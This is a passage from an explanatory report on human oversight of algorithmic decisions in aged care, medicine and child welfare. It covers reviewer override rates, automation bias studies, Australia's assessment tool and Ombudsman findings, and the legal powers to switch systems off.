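That rate is high, but it isn't the tool's error rate, for the same reasons as with American insurance appeals. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have got what they wanted another way, such as through a new assessment, while others may have given up. Some of the 132 changes may have corrected a wrong answer on the form rather than a fault in the algorithm.

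The 59% also doesn't measure how often the tool sets the wrong level from accurate answers. A reviewer who has to apply the same Rules can correct the answers and rerun the calculation, but if the answers were already right, she presumably gets the same level. The government later planned a law to give the head of the department discretion over such cases, which suggests that ordinary reviews didn't provide it. If so, the people whose answers were accurate but whose level was still wrong may be among the 92 whose decisions reviewers affirmed.

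Someone whose needs have grown can ask for a new assessment, but they have to wait for that too. The Australian National Audit Office reported that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment outside hospital in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have higher levels, so they have much more reason to notice and report levels that are too low than levels that are too high. Examples like these show how the tool can fail, but not how often it does.

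### What the Ombudsman took from Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight and accessible reviews. By then many people, including Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, were comparing the tool to Robodebt.

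From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt, which used software to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a man might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while he was on benefits. The software would turn his A$26,000 into A$1,000 for every fortnight, so he appeared to have been earning while he claimed, and the government would send him a bill. The method had no legal basis, and the government eventually had to repay the money. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

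Two of its recommendations apply to the IAT. One was that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Anderson, in his report of 26 October 2026, found that the department had complied with neither.

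Officials had the first recommendation in mind before the launch. On 19 October 2025 one of them wrote to colleagues that independent experts could examine the algorithm, "as it is not a black box model". The official added that the tool was as transparent as the algorithm for residential care funding, whose equations are also missing from the Rules. A year later Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

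The official and Anderson were describing different things. The official meant that the method is simple enough for an expert to follow, unlike a large neural network. Anderson meant that outsiders could not follow it because the department had not shown them enough. Idaho's budget formula, which consisted of addition and subtraction, was a black box in Anderson's sense until a lawsuit forced the state to reveal it.

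In one respect, the IAT is harder to challenge than Robodebt was. Robodebt's sums departed from the law, so a court could find the debts unlawful and order them corrected. Under the IAT, the Rules prescribe the algorithm's result, so a level can be far too low for someone and still be the level the law requires. In that case, only a change in the law will help.

Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also thought that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules, and possibly still did. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian story on his report, says he also criticised the department for not checking whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed,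 and for not making sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts. According to Social Mag, he also found that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults.

The department had argued that clinical judgement still shapes the result, because assessors use it to fill in the form. That assurance is much weaker if the department doesn't know which assessors are clinically qualified. This is also a problem for people who want the override back, because the same assessors would be using it.

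Anderson's investigation drew on complaints and case histories, which were enough to criticise how the department built and ran the system. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong, although Orange City Life gives a different impression by reporting that many were inappropriate. Anderson asked for an independent clinical evaluation to find out how well the algorithm works.

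The department replied by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and that the government had described them in a way that suggested otherwise. He seems right about the trials, given what Taylor Fry had been asked to do. The 200,000 later assessments are better evidence that the department kept working on the formula, but they also predate the system in which nobody could override the result.

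On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department acted on one of Anderson's complaints by publishing information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. To do that, they would need every threshold and weight in the equations, so that they could enter a real person's answers and check whether they got the same level. This would catch a programming mistake like the one Arkansas made over cerebral palsy, but it wouldn't show whether level 3 is enough for the person who got it.

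### Three proposals for putting a person back

By the time Anderson reported, the Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced the bill, and the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. Only Labor voted against it in the Senate on 2 July 2026. To become law, the bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

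On the same day, the minister said the government would design its own solution. A delegate who disagreed with a result could escalate the case to the System Governor, the secretary of the health department, who could then use discretion. The government announced this route again on 16 October and expects it to begin in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When |
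|---|---|---|
| The Senate's bill | A qualified assessor | She believes that the tool has underestimated the person's needs or priority |
| The Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests |
| The government's escalation route | The secretary of the department, if a delegate refers the case | Exceptional circumstances |

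The Senate's bill gives the power to override to the assessor who did the interview, but she could only raise a level that was too low, not reduce one that was too high. That protects the person being assessed, but it would also raise spending and would not address the department's concerns about consistency. Anderson's test could apply in both directions, and it gives the decision to a delegate who did not do the interview.

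Under the government's route, the assessor who has met the applicant can't change the level. The secretary can, but hasn't met the applicant and will depend on what the delegate writes down. The best argument for this arrangement is that central decisions would probably be more consistent than thousands of individual ones.

Whether the route works will depend on how many cases go through it. If delegates referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, that would be 2,000 cases, or about eight every working day. The secretary would need a team to decide them, and that team would soon need rules about what counts as exceptional. If the department instead kept the numbers down by treating referrals the way it treated improper overrides, many assessors would stop making them. Anderson doubted that the plan announced in July was enough. The department only "noted" the recommendation to let delegates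 substitute their own decisions, and pointed back to this narrower route.

In late November a Senate committee recommended an immediate change in the law to allow an override at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home, according to Head Topics. Senators on the committee argued that the two algorithms often underestimate what people need. The Labor members did not comment on the recommendations and said they would wait for the final report, which the committee has postponed until November 2027.

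The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities. It plans to publish the results and table them in Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the tool's levels with clinicians' judgements, as Anderson's call for a clinical evaluation would require, they will have the first real estimate of how often the tool is wrong. The escalation route is due to open some months before the results are published, so officials will have to decide which cases are exceptional without knowing how common the errors are.

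## Do people with the power to override catch the errors?

Letting Australian assessors override the algorithm again would make home-care levels more accurate only if they corrected more errors than they introduced. The same is true of dermatologists who check DERM's discharges and doctors who check refusals of cover.

### When overriding reduces errors

Three numbers settle the matter. Call the algorithm's error rate e, the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects c, and the share of its right results that the reviewer spoils s. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

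e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer spoils 5% of the 900 right results.

| | Reviewer corrects 60% of errors | Reviewer corrects 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer misses | 40 | 70 |
| Right results the reviewer spoils | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong results at the end | 85 | 115 |

The first reviewer improves on the algorithm's 100 errors and the second makes things worse. The break-even point is 45%.

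If an algorithm gives nine right results for every wrong one, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one to correct more errors than she introduces. If the algorithm erred in only 1% of cases, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. So a reviewer who helped with the first version of a system may do harm after an upgrade, even though she works exactly as she did before.

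Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Clinicians overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. At that rate, if DERM proposed to discharge 300 of every 1,000 people, a second read would send 120 to 150 of them to a dermatologist. It would find about two more cancers, on the estimate NICE received. If all errors count equally, the second read adds far more than it corrects. But if missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, the two cancers count for as much as 200 appointments, which is more than the second read adds, so it is worth doing. Somebody has to choose that weighting, because the formula does not supply it.

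### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias lowers c. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes s larger. People who have seen a tool make mistakes may start ignoring it, even if it is more accurate than they are. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and aircraft cockpits, where there is a right answer to find, and aversion in forecasting, where even the best forecaster is often wrong.

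A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop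 among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

ChatGPT-4o's age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that every doctor had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In Jabbour's earlier experiment with American clinicians, flawed advice was worse than none by about 11 points.

Half of the suggestions in the flawed group were wrong, far more than any hospital would tolerate. A doctor who spotted the first error may have become suspicious of the rest. In a clinic where the software is wrong once in a hundred cases, she might have stopped checking long before an error appeared. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues came closer to those conditions. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, and made the first ten suggestions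 correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Warnings can help if they are about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another randomised trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each suggestion, which the researchers had derived from the ratings of three other AI models. These doctors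 scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The traffic light may work less well outside a trial, because other models can easily detect an error that a researcher has planted but may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

These trials measured how much harm bad advice does. Whether a doctor's final say is worth having also depends on how often doctors reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer with citations from a program called CORA and could change their own. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to CORA's right answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted CORA's wrong answer 64.6% of the time.

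The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, so it clearly helped them. The study's counts are detailed enough to work out how CORA would have done alone, and therefore whether the doctors improved on it.

| Who decides | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors, after seeing CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 |

CORA got 92 of 736 answers wrong, an error rate (e) of 12.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of those errors (c = 34%) and changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones (s = 10%). They would have had to correct more than 73% of CORA's errors for their involvement to reduce the total number of errors.

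This is close to a worst case for doctors. The questions came from published tests, which the model may have seen in training. The doctors couldn't examine a patient or ask a follow-up question, so they had no information about the case that CORA lacked.

The citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. When doctors thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, but an experiment with lay people found a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with AI advice based on photographs and specifications. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the two sources agreed. But the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or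 not the sources agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call screeners in child protection have what Chanda's doctors lacked, because they hear an allegation that the software knows nothing about.

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It predicts how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again, and converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", but the screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

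For a time, a technical fault replaced some of the family records fed to the model with zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and her colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been. The fault allowed them to study errors that no ethics committee would have let them create deliberately in a real hotline. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

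Screeners took the tool into account but sometimes overrode it. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterwards it chose more families with high scores. Screeners investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. These choices look sound, because social workers who visited the underestimated families opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

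The result for the mistaken labels is less impressive. A family that should not have had the label still had a better than even chance of being investigated, though in some of those cases the call itself may have justified an investigation. These errors were also unusually easy to catch, because screeners could look up the correct records. The study provides less evidence about cases where the records are right but the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

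In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues asked whether screeners made the tool's decisions fairer between races. They compared the real decisions with those the county would have made if it had investigated every child with a high score. Shortly before publication, the county sent them better data, and they reran all their analyses. The corrected figures are in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

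| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (imaginary rule) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last two gaps were 9 and 20 points in the original paper, so its main finding still held. The gap in the workers' own decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced, but their discretion prevented a larger disparity that automation would have introduced. However, the imaginary rule would have sent 58% of all the children for investigation, more than the county investigated, and a rule with a higher threshold might have produced a different gap.

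Correcting the data reversed one of the original paper's findings. The tool alone had made more accurate decisions than the workers, by 4.5 points, but with the corrected data it was less accurate, by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it is based on how well workers predicted the outcomes the tool was built to predict, and workers are trying to do something else. For example, a child may be very likely to enter foster care within two years even when this week's phone call gives no reason for a visit.

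The best evidence since then comes from a Colorado county that used a similar tool from the same designers. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For a random half of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, which they were free to disregard.

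Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The county did not investigate more families overall, so the teams must have chosen better which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

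Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to piece together a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation, such as who had custody and what had changed. If so, the tool helped by informing the teams' own judgement, and counting how often they agreed with the score would not have shown this benefit.

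The trial has limits. The tool's designers helped to run it, and only about 4% of the children were Black, too few for firm conclusions about race. It also had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, because the law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the tool would have done better than the tool alone, but they base this on simulations. They also summarise before-and-after studies of such tools elsewhere, which found that racial disparities narrowed but that effects on children's welfare were less clear.

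### Green's argument against relying on a human

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks governments have put far too much faith in people's ability to oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that staff may disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

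He first objects that the research doesn't support any of these approaches. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Training people and telling them to check the machine have not eliminated automation bias.

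His second objection follows from the first. Suppose an agency wants to buy a risk score that is wrong too often to be used alone. A rule requiring human oversight lets the agency buy it anyway, on the assumption that staff will catch the errors. If staff can't, the rule has made a bad system look safe, and they may also take the blame.

Green also criticizes regulators' advice that a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. One reason to share his concern is that if an algorithm is right nine times out of ten and managers tell staff to disagree more, most of the extra disagreements will probably overturn correct results.

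Before using an algorithm for an important decision, he would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

The reply to Green is that oversight works under the right conditions. Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores. Green's article acknowledges this exception, and it predates the Colorado trial. His examples of failure are also less clear-cut than they look. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release someone may be making an error, or may give some other risk more weight than the algorithm's designers did.

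Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms therefore seems too broad, at least for child protection. But he is still right about policy, because most of these laws rest on the assumption that oversight works. The Colorado county spent 17 months testing whether it does, and its trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

### What reviewers need, and how to test whether they have it

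*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) lists four conditions for meaningful oversight, drawn from work by van de Sande and colleagues. A reviewer needs knowledge (epistemic capacity), time (cognitive space) and authority (decisional authority), and their intervention must affect the outcome (intervention effectiveness). These conditions resemble the legal test of meaningful human involvement, but an organisation can also measure them.

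A reviewer needs to know where the algorithm tends to fail and, ideally, to have information about the case that the algorithm lacks. Allegheny's screeners had both the call and the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Even experienced staff can lose skills. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting disease unaided after working routinely with AI.

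An organisation can test knowledge by seeding errors, as the researchers in Pakistan did. It would add invented cases with wrong results to the reviewers' queue and count how many they corrected. If they corrected 30 out of 50, the best estimate of c would be 60%, though the true figure could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To estimate s, the organisation would also need to add invented cases with right results. It would have to make sure that no invented case led to a real prescription or home visit. It should also keep the planted errors rare, since reviewers who meet one every few minutes will be more alert than usual.

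*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, lists long shifts and falling vigilance among the likely causes of automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says the bias also grows as advice becomes harder to check. A minute may be enough to check a dose against a chart, but not to decide whether a child is safe. Software can record how long each review takes, and managers can compare the share of seeded errors that staff catch on busy and quiet days. If that share falls sharply when the queue is long, reviewers need fewer cases, and more training probably won't help.

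**Authority.** Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to disregard a mandatory label but not to investigate a family with a low score, which may be one reason they corrected low scores more readily. In Colorado, staff faced no professional consequences for not using the tool. Even if Australia's assessors recognised every wrong level of home support, they could correct none of them, because they may not change the level. To check whether staff have the authority to override, an organisation can count how many overrides managers reverse and look at whether staff who override often get worse appraisals. It can also ask reviewers in confidence whether they have accepted results they thought were wrong.

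An override helps only if it reaches the person in time. A doctor who reviews Nolla's acne prescriptions once a week can stop the next tube of cream but not the first. An organisation can record how many overrides take effect before the original result does. Finding out whether overrides do any good is harder and needs information from outside the process. This is why the Colorado researchers used hospital records rather than the child-protection agency's own judgement of its decisions.

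The override rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, but many organisations will be tempted to audit only that rate because their software already records it. If two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases with 100 errors, and each changes 100 results, both have an override rate of 10%, regardless of how many errors each one corrected.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
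| Wrong results corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Right results spoiled | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong results at the end | 80 | 180 |

An override rate does not show whether reviewers catch errors. Two reviewers could each override 10% of decisions, even if one did no better than someone choosing cases at random. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same objection to studies that measure only how often people agree with AI. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. For example, a fall from 10% to 1% after managers raise the daily quota would suggest that reviewers have stopped checking decisions.

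To find out whether reviewers catch the errors, the organisation needs experts to decide a random sample of cases again, including ones where the reviewer accepted the algorithm's result, without seeing what the algorithm or the reviewer decided. The answer still depends on which experts it uses. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people judging 27 medical images with help from AI wrongly followed it in 11.4% of trials according to the dataset's original labels, but in 7.8% according to an independent radiologist standard. A council auditing care hours would find it even harder to say who was right, because two experienced assessors can disagree about whether the same person needs eight hours or twelve.

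## Who can switch a system off when it is judged unfit?

An audit that re-decides a sample of cases may show that reviewers miss most of the algorithm's errors. Managers can respond by giving reviewers smaller caseloads or better information. If that fails, somebody has to switch the system off, because overriding individual results corrects only the errors that reviewers notice.

Whether a system is bad enough to be unfit depends on what would replace it. Software that misses 5% of skin cancers may still do less harm than a four-month wait for a dermatologist.

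### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can stop | Legal basis | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or care worker | One result | Professional judgement; EU AI Act, Article 14 | She thinks the result is wrong | At once |
| Deployer | The system on its own sites | Control over its own service; in the EU, a duty under Article 26 | Reason to think that normal use puts people at risk | Whenever it chooses; in the EU, without undue delay |
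| Developer | Every copy it has supplied | EU AI Act, Article 20; US recall rules | A breach of the Act, or a device that may harm health | Immediately in the EU; usually voluntary in the US |
| Regulator | Supply and use in its country | EU AI Act, Article 79; US device law | A breach that creates a risk (EU); probable serious harm (US) | At most 15 working days to obey an EU order; a US stop order applies at once |
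| Court or legislature | Any use within its jurisdiction | Constitution or statute | Illegality, or a political decision | Sometimes weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one |

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the wording in force since July 2026, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. It doesn't specify which employee may press it, so each hospital has to decide. Clinicians can ignore a system's advice without a button, and some ignore good advice because they fear liability.

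Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to suspend a system if it has reason to think that the system puts people at risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also tell the developer and the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. As the Act defines these terms, a recall also reaches hospitals that already have the system, but a withdrawal only stops further supply, so withdrawn software may still be running.

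A regulator that suspects a risk must first evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, *Article 79* lets it order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and the developer has at most 15 working days to comply. If the developer does too little, the regulator must provisionally restrict or ban the system. The 15 days start with the order and the evaluation has no fixed deadline, so the process could take months. Regulators have had these powers since August 2026, but the main high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 or later, so there are few breaches to find until then. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) adds that for medical devices the regulator uses the procedures in device law instead, if those procedures protect people equally well.

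England relies on two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the software, including social care providers. The current versions date from 2018. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards and extended it to IT suppliers, but for now organisations need only "have regard to" these two, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Focus groups told NHS England that the standards lack rules on AI and are weak on monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. An NHS trust can stop a system without relying on either standard, because it runs the service. But because the standards have little legal force, a trust that fails to look for problems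 may face few consequences.

In the United States, developers start nearly all medical device recalls, which can be as small as a software patch. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must normally report this to the FDA within 10 working days. If the company won't act and the device will probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell users to stop using it. The FDA can then order a full recall after offering the company a hearing.

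None of this applies to software that isn't a medical device. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, note that many administrative tools are outside the FDA's authority, and some are outside federal regulation altogether. No recall system covers a child-welfare score or a home-care formula. If the agency using one won't stop, people have to go to court or persuade legislators. In Arkansas, seven people sued over the state's home-care algorithm. The court issued a temporary order fairly quickly, but it didn't bar the state from using the algorithm until about 16 months after they sued. The GDPR provides another route in Europe by letting data protection authorities ban an organisation from processing personal data.

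### How an organisation finds out that a system is failing

A system's performance can drift after launch because patients, equipment or clinical practice change while the software stays the same. The performance of fixed rules can drift too, as with Idaho's budget formula, which the state knew it should recalibrate every year but did not.

The most direct way to check the software is to compare its results with what turned out to be true, but that can take months. Until then, *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes monitoring whether the inputs and outputs stay stable and how far the predictions have moved from their pattern at launch. Suppose an alert normally goes off for 9 of a ward's 100 patients each day. Chance alone would push the number above 17 on only about one day a year, so 21 alerts would be a good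 reason to investigate. They wouldn't prove the software was wrong, because the patients might be sicker.

Errors that affect one group of patients are much harder to detect. If a hospital used software to assess 1,000 people a month for skin cancer, including 50 with brown or black skin, and 6% of each group had cancer, there would be 36 cancers a year in the smaller group. If the software missed 5% of them, the hospital should expect about two misses a year, but by chance it would get four or more in about one year in ten. Four misses would therefore be weak evidence that the software did worse on darker skin, and the hospital would hear of them only if the patients came back. Pooling results across hospitals helps. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry at the American College of Radiology that collects results from certain AI tools and can reveal trends sooner than any single hospital's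 data.

Patients and their families are often the first to notice ordinary medical harm. But Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families rarely know when a hospital has used AI, so they can't report it as a cause. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its normal incident form. A flagged report goes to a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team, who work with the two people responsible for that tool. Dashboards show trends to committees on AI, patient safety and quality, and serious events can go to the leaders of AI governance.

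NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says organisations in England should keep a log of safety incidents and report important ones to the manufacturer, the commissioner (the body that pays for the service) and the national reporting system. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must report a death to the regulator within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15.

Joyce and colleagues recommend agreeing on safety thresholds, a plan for pausing the tool and a substitute way of working before launch. The ICE Community, a trade site, reports that the American College of Radiology similarly advises departments to "define stop rules". The people who chose the software may otherwise find a reason to wait another week each time the figures get worse. They can still wait if there is a rule, but they have to explain why they are breaking it.

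Somebody also needs the authority to apply the rule. Utah's medical licensing board could ask the state to suspend Doctronic but couldn't order it to. Inside a hospital, the people who see the data may have just as little power. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) says that clinicians who help decide on clinical AI must have real authority, not just an advisory role, and that hospitals must test their route for taking a problem to the board. The guide is voluntary, and it lets hospitals with fewer than 200 beds leave the coordination to one manager part-time. *The EU AI Act*, a paper on what the Act requires of hospitals, suggests that most hospitals don't yet have the kind of committee the Act's oversight rules call for.

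### Michigan paused a sepsis alert within weeks

The University of Michigan's hospital used software from the records company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recalculated each patient's risk from their medical record, including temperature. In spring 2020, Covid filled the hospital with feverish patients, and nurses reported too many alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee turned the alerts off in April.

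Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, explained the decision in a 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Before the pandemic, a fever in hospital was a fairly good sign of a bacterial infection. Covid weakened that link, and the model had no way to detect the change.

Wong and colleagues later counted the same model's alerts at 24 American hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43% at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients who set one off rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since severe Covid can cause sepsis, but nurses who get twice as many alerts per patient have less time for each alert.

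Michigan could act quickly, without waiting for Epic or a regulator, because it already had a committee with the authority to decide and because its staff could go on recognising sepsis as they had before the software.

But the nurses could notice only one of the model's faults. In another 2021 study, Wong and colleagues checked its performance on 38,455 Michigan hospital stays from before the pandemic. At the threshold they tested, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had it. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. If the figures are roughly right, the model had been missing most sepsis cases for more than a year before the pause. Staff don't complain about alerts that never go off, so a hospital has to look for missed cases itself.

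### Oregon replaced its child-welfare score

Oregon began using its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. Like the Allegheny County tool that inspired it, the tool gave hotline staff a risk score.

In April 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of the Allegheny tool, drawing on an early version of Cheng and colleagues' research on racial disparities. In May, Oregon's Department of Human Services emailed staff that they would stop using the state's own score at the end of June. The Associated Press reported that the department had decided this after an "extensive analysis" and wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated.

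The department gave the reporters no details of those disparities. A spokesman said only that the tool would no longer be necessary because it couldn't work with the state's new screening process. Outsiders can't tell how much the evidence of bias influenced the decision to drop the tool, or whether the new process just made the score obsolete. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity about Allegheny contributed.

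Oregon had a replacement ready. Hotline staff moved to Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that many American child-welfare agencies already used. The department could therefore stop using the score on a fixed date without leaving staff to invent a new method. But switching in July did not help a family that the old score had wrongly marked as high-risk in March. Any investigation that followed would stay on the family's record and could make the next call about them look more serious.

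### What makes switching off hard

Few researchers have asked staff what happens after an AI tool is withdrawn. *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology*, a study from City St George's, University of London (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026), is an exception. It examines an NHS trust that had stopped using a tool for sorting chest X-rays. The trust's earlier surveys appear to be those reported by Togher, Dean and colleagues (2024), in which the tool flagged signs of possible lung cancer so that the patient could have a CT scan the same day.

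| Survey | Replies | Saw a benefit for patients | Saw a logistical burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 45 of 195 | 71% | Not given |
| One month after launch | 29 of 195 | 66% | 52% |
| Seven months after launch | 53 of 195 | 68% | 26% |
| Two months after withdrawal | 40 of 187 | 70% | 35% |

Staff seem to have had about the same opinion of the tool after it was removed as before it was introduced. There were too few replies to conclude more. With 40 replies, the true figure behind the 70% could be anywhere from about 55% to 82% because of sampling error alone, and the 147 people who didn't answer may have felt differently. The surveys were also anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the same people answered each time.

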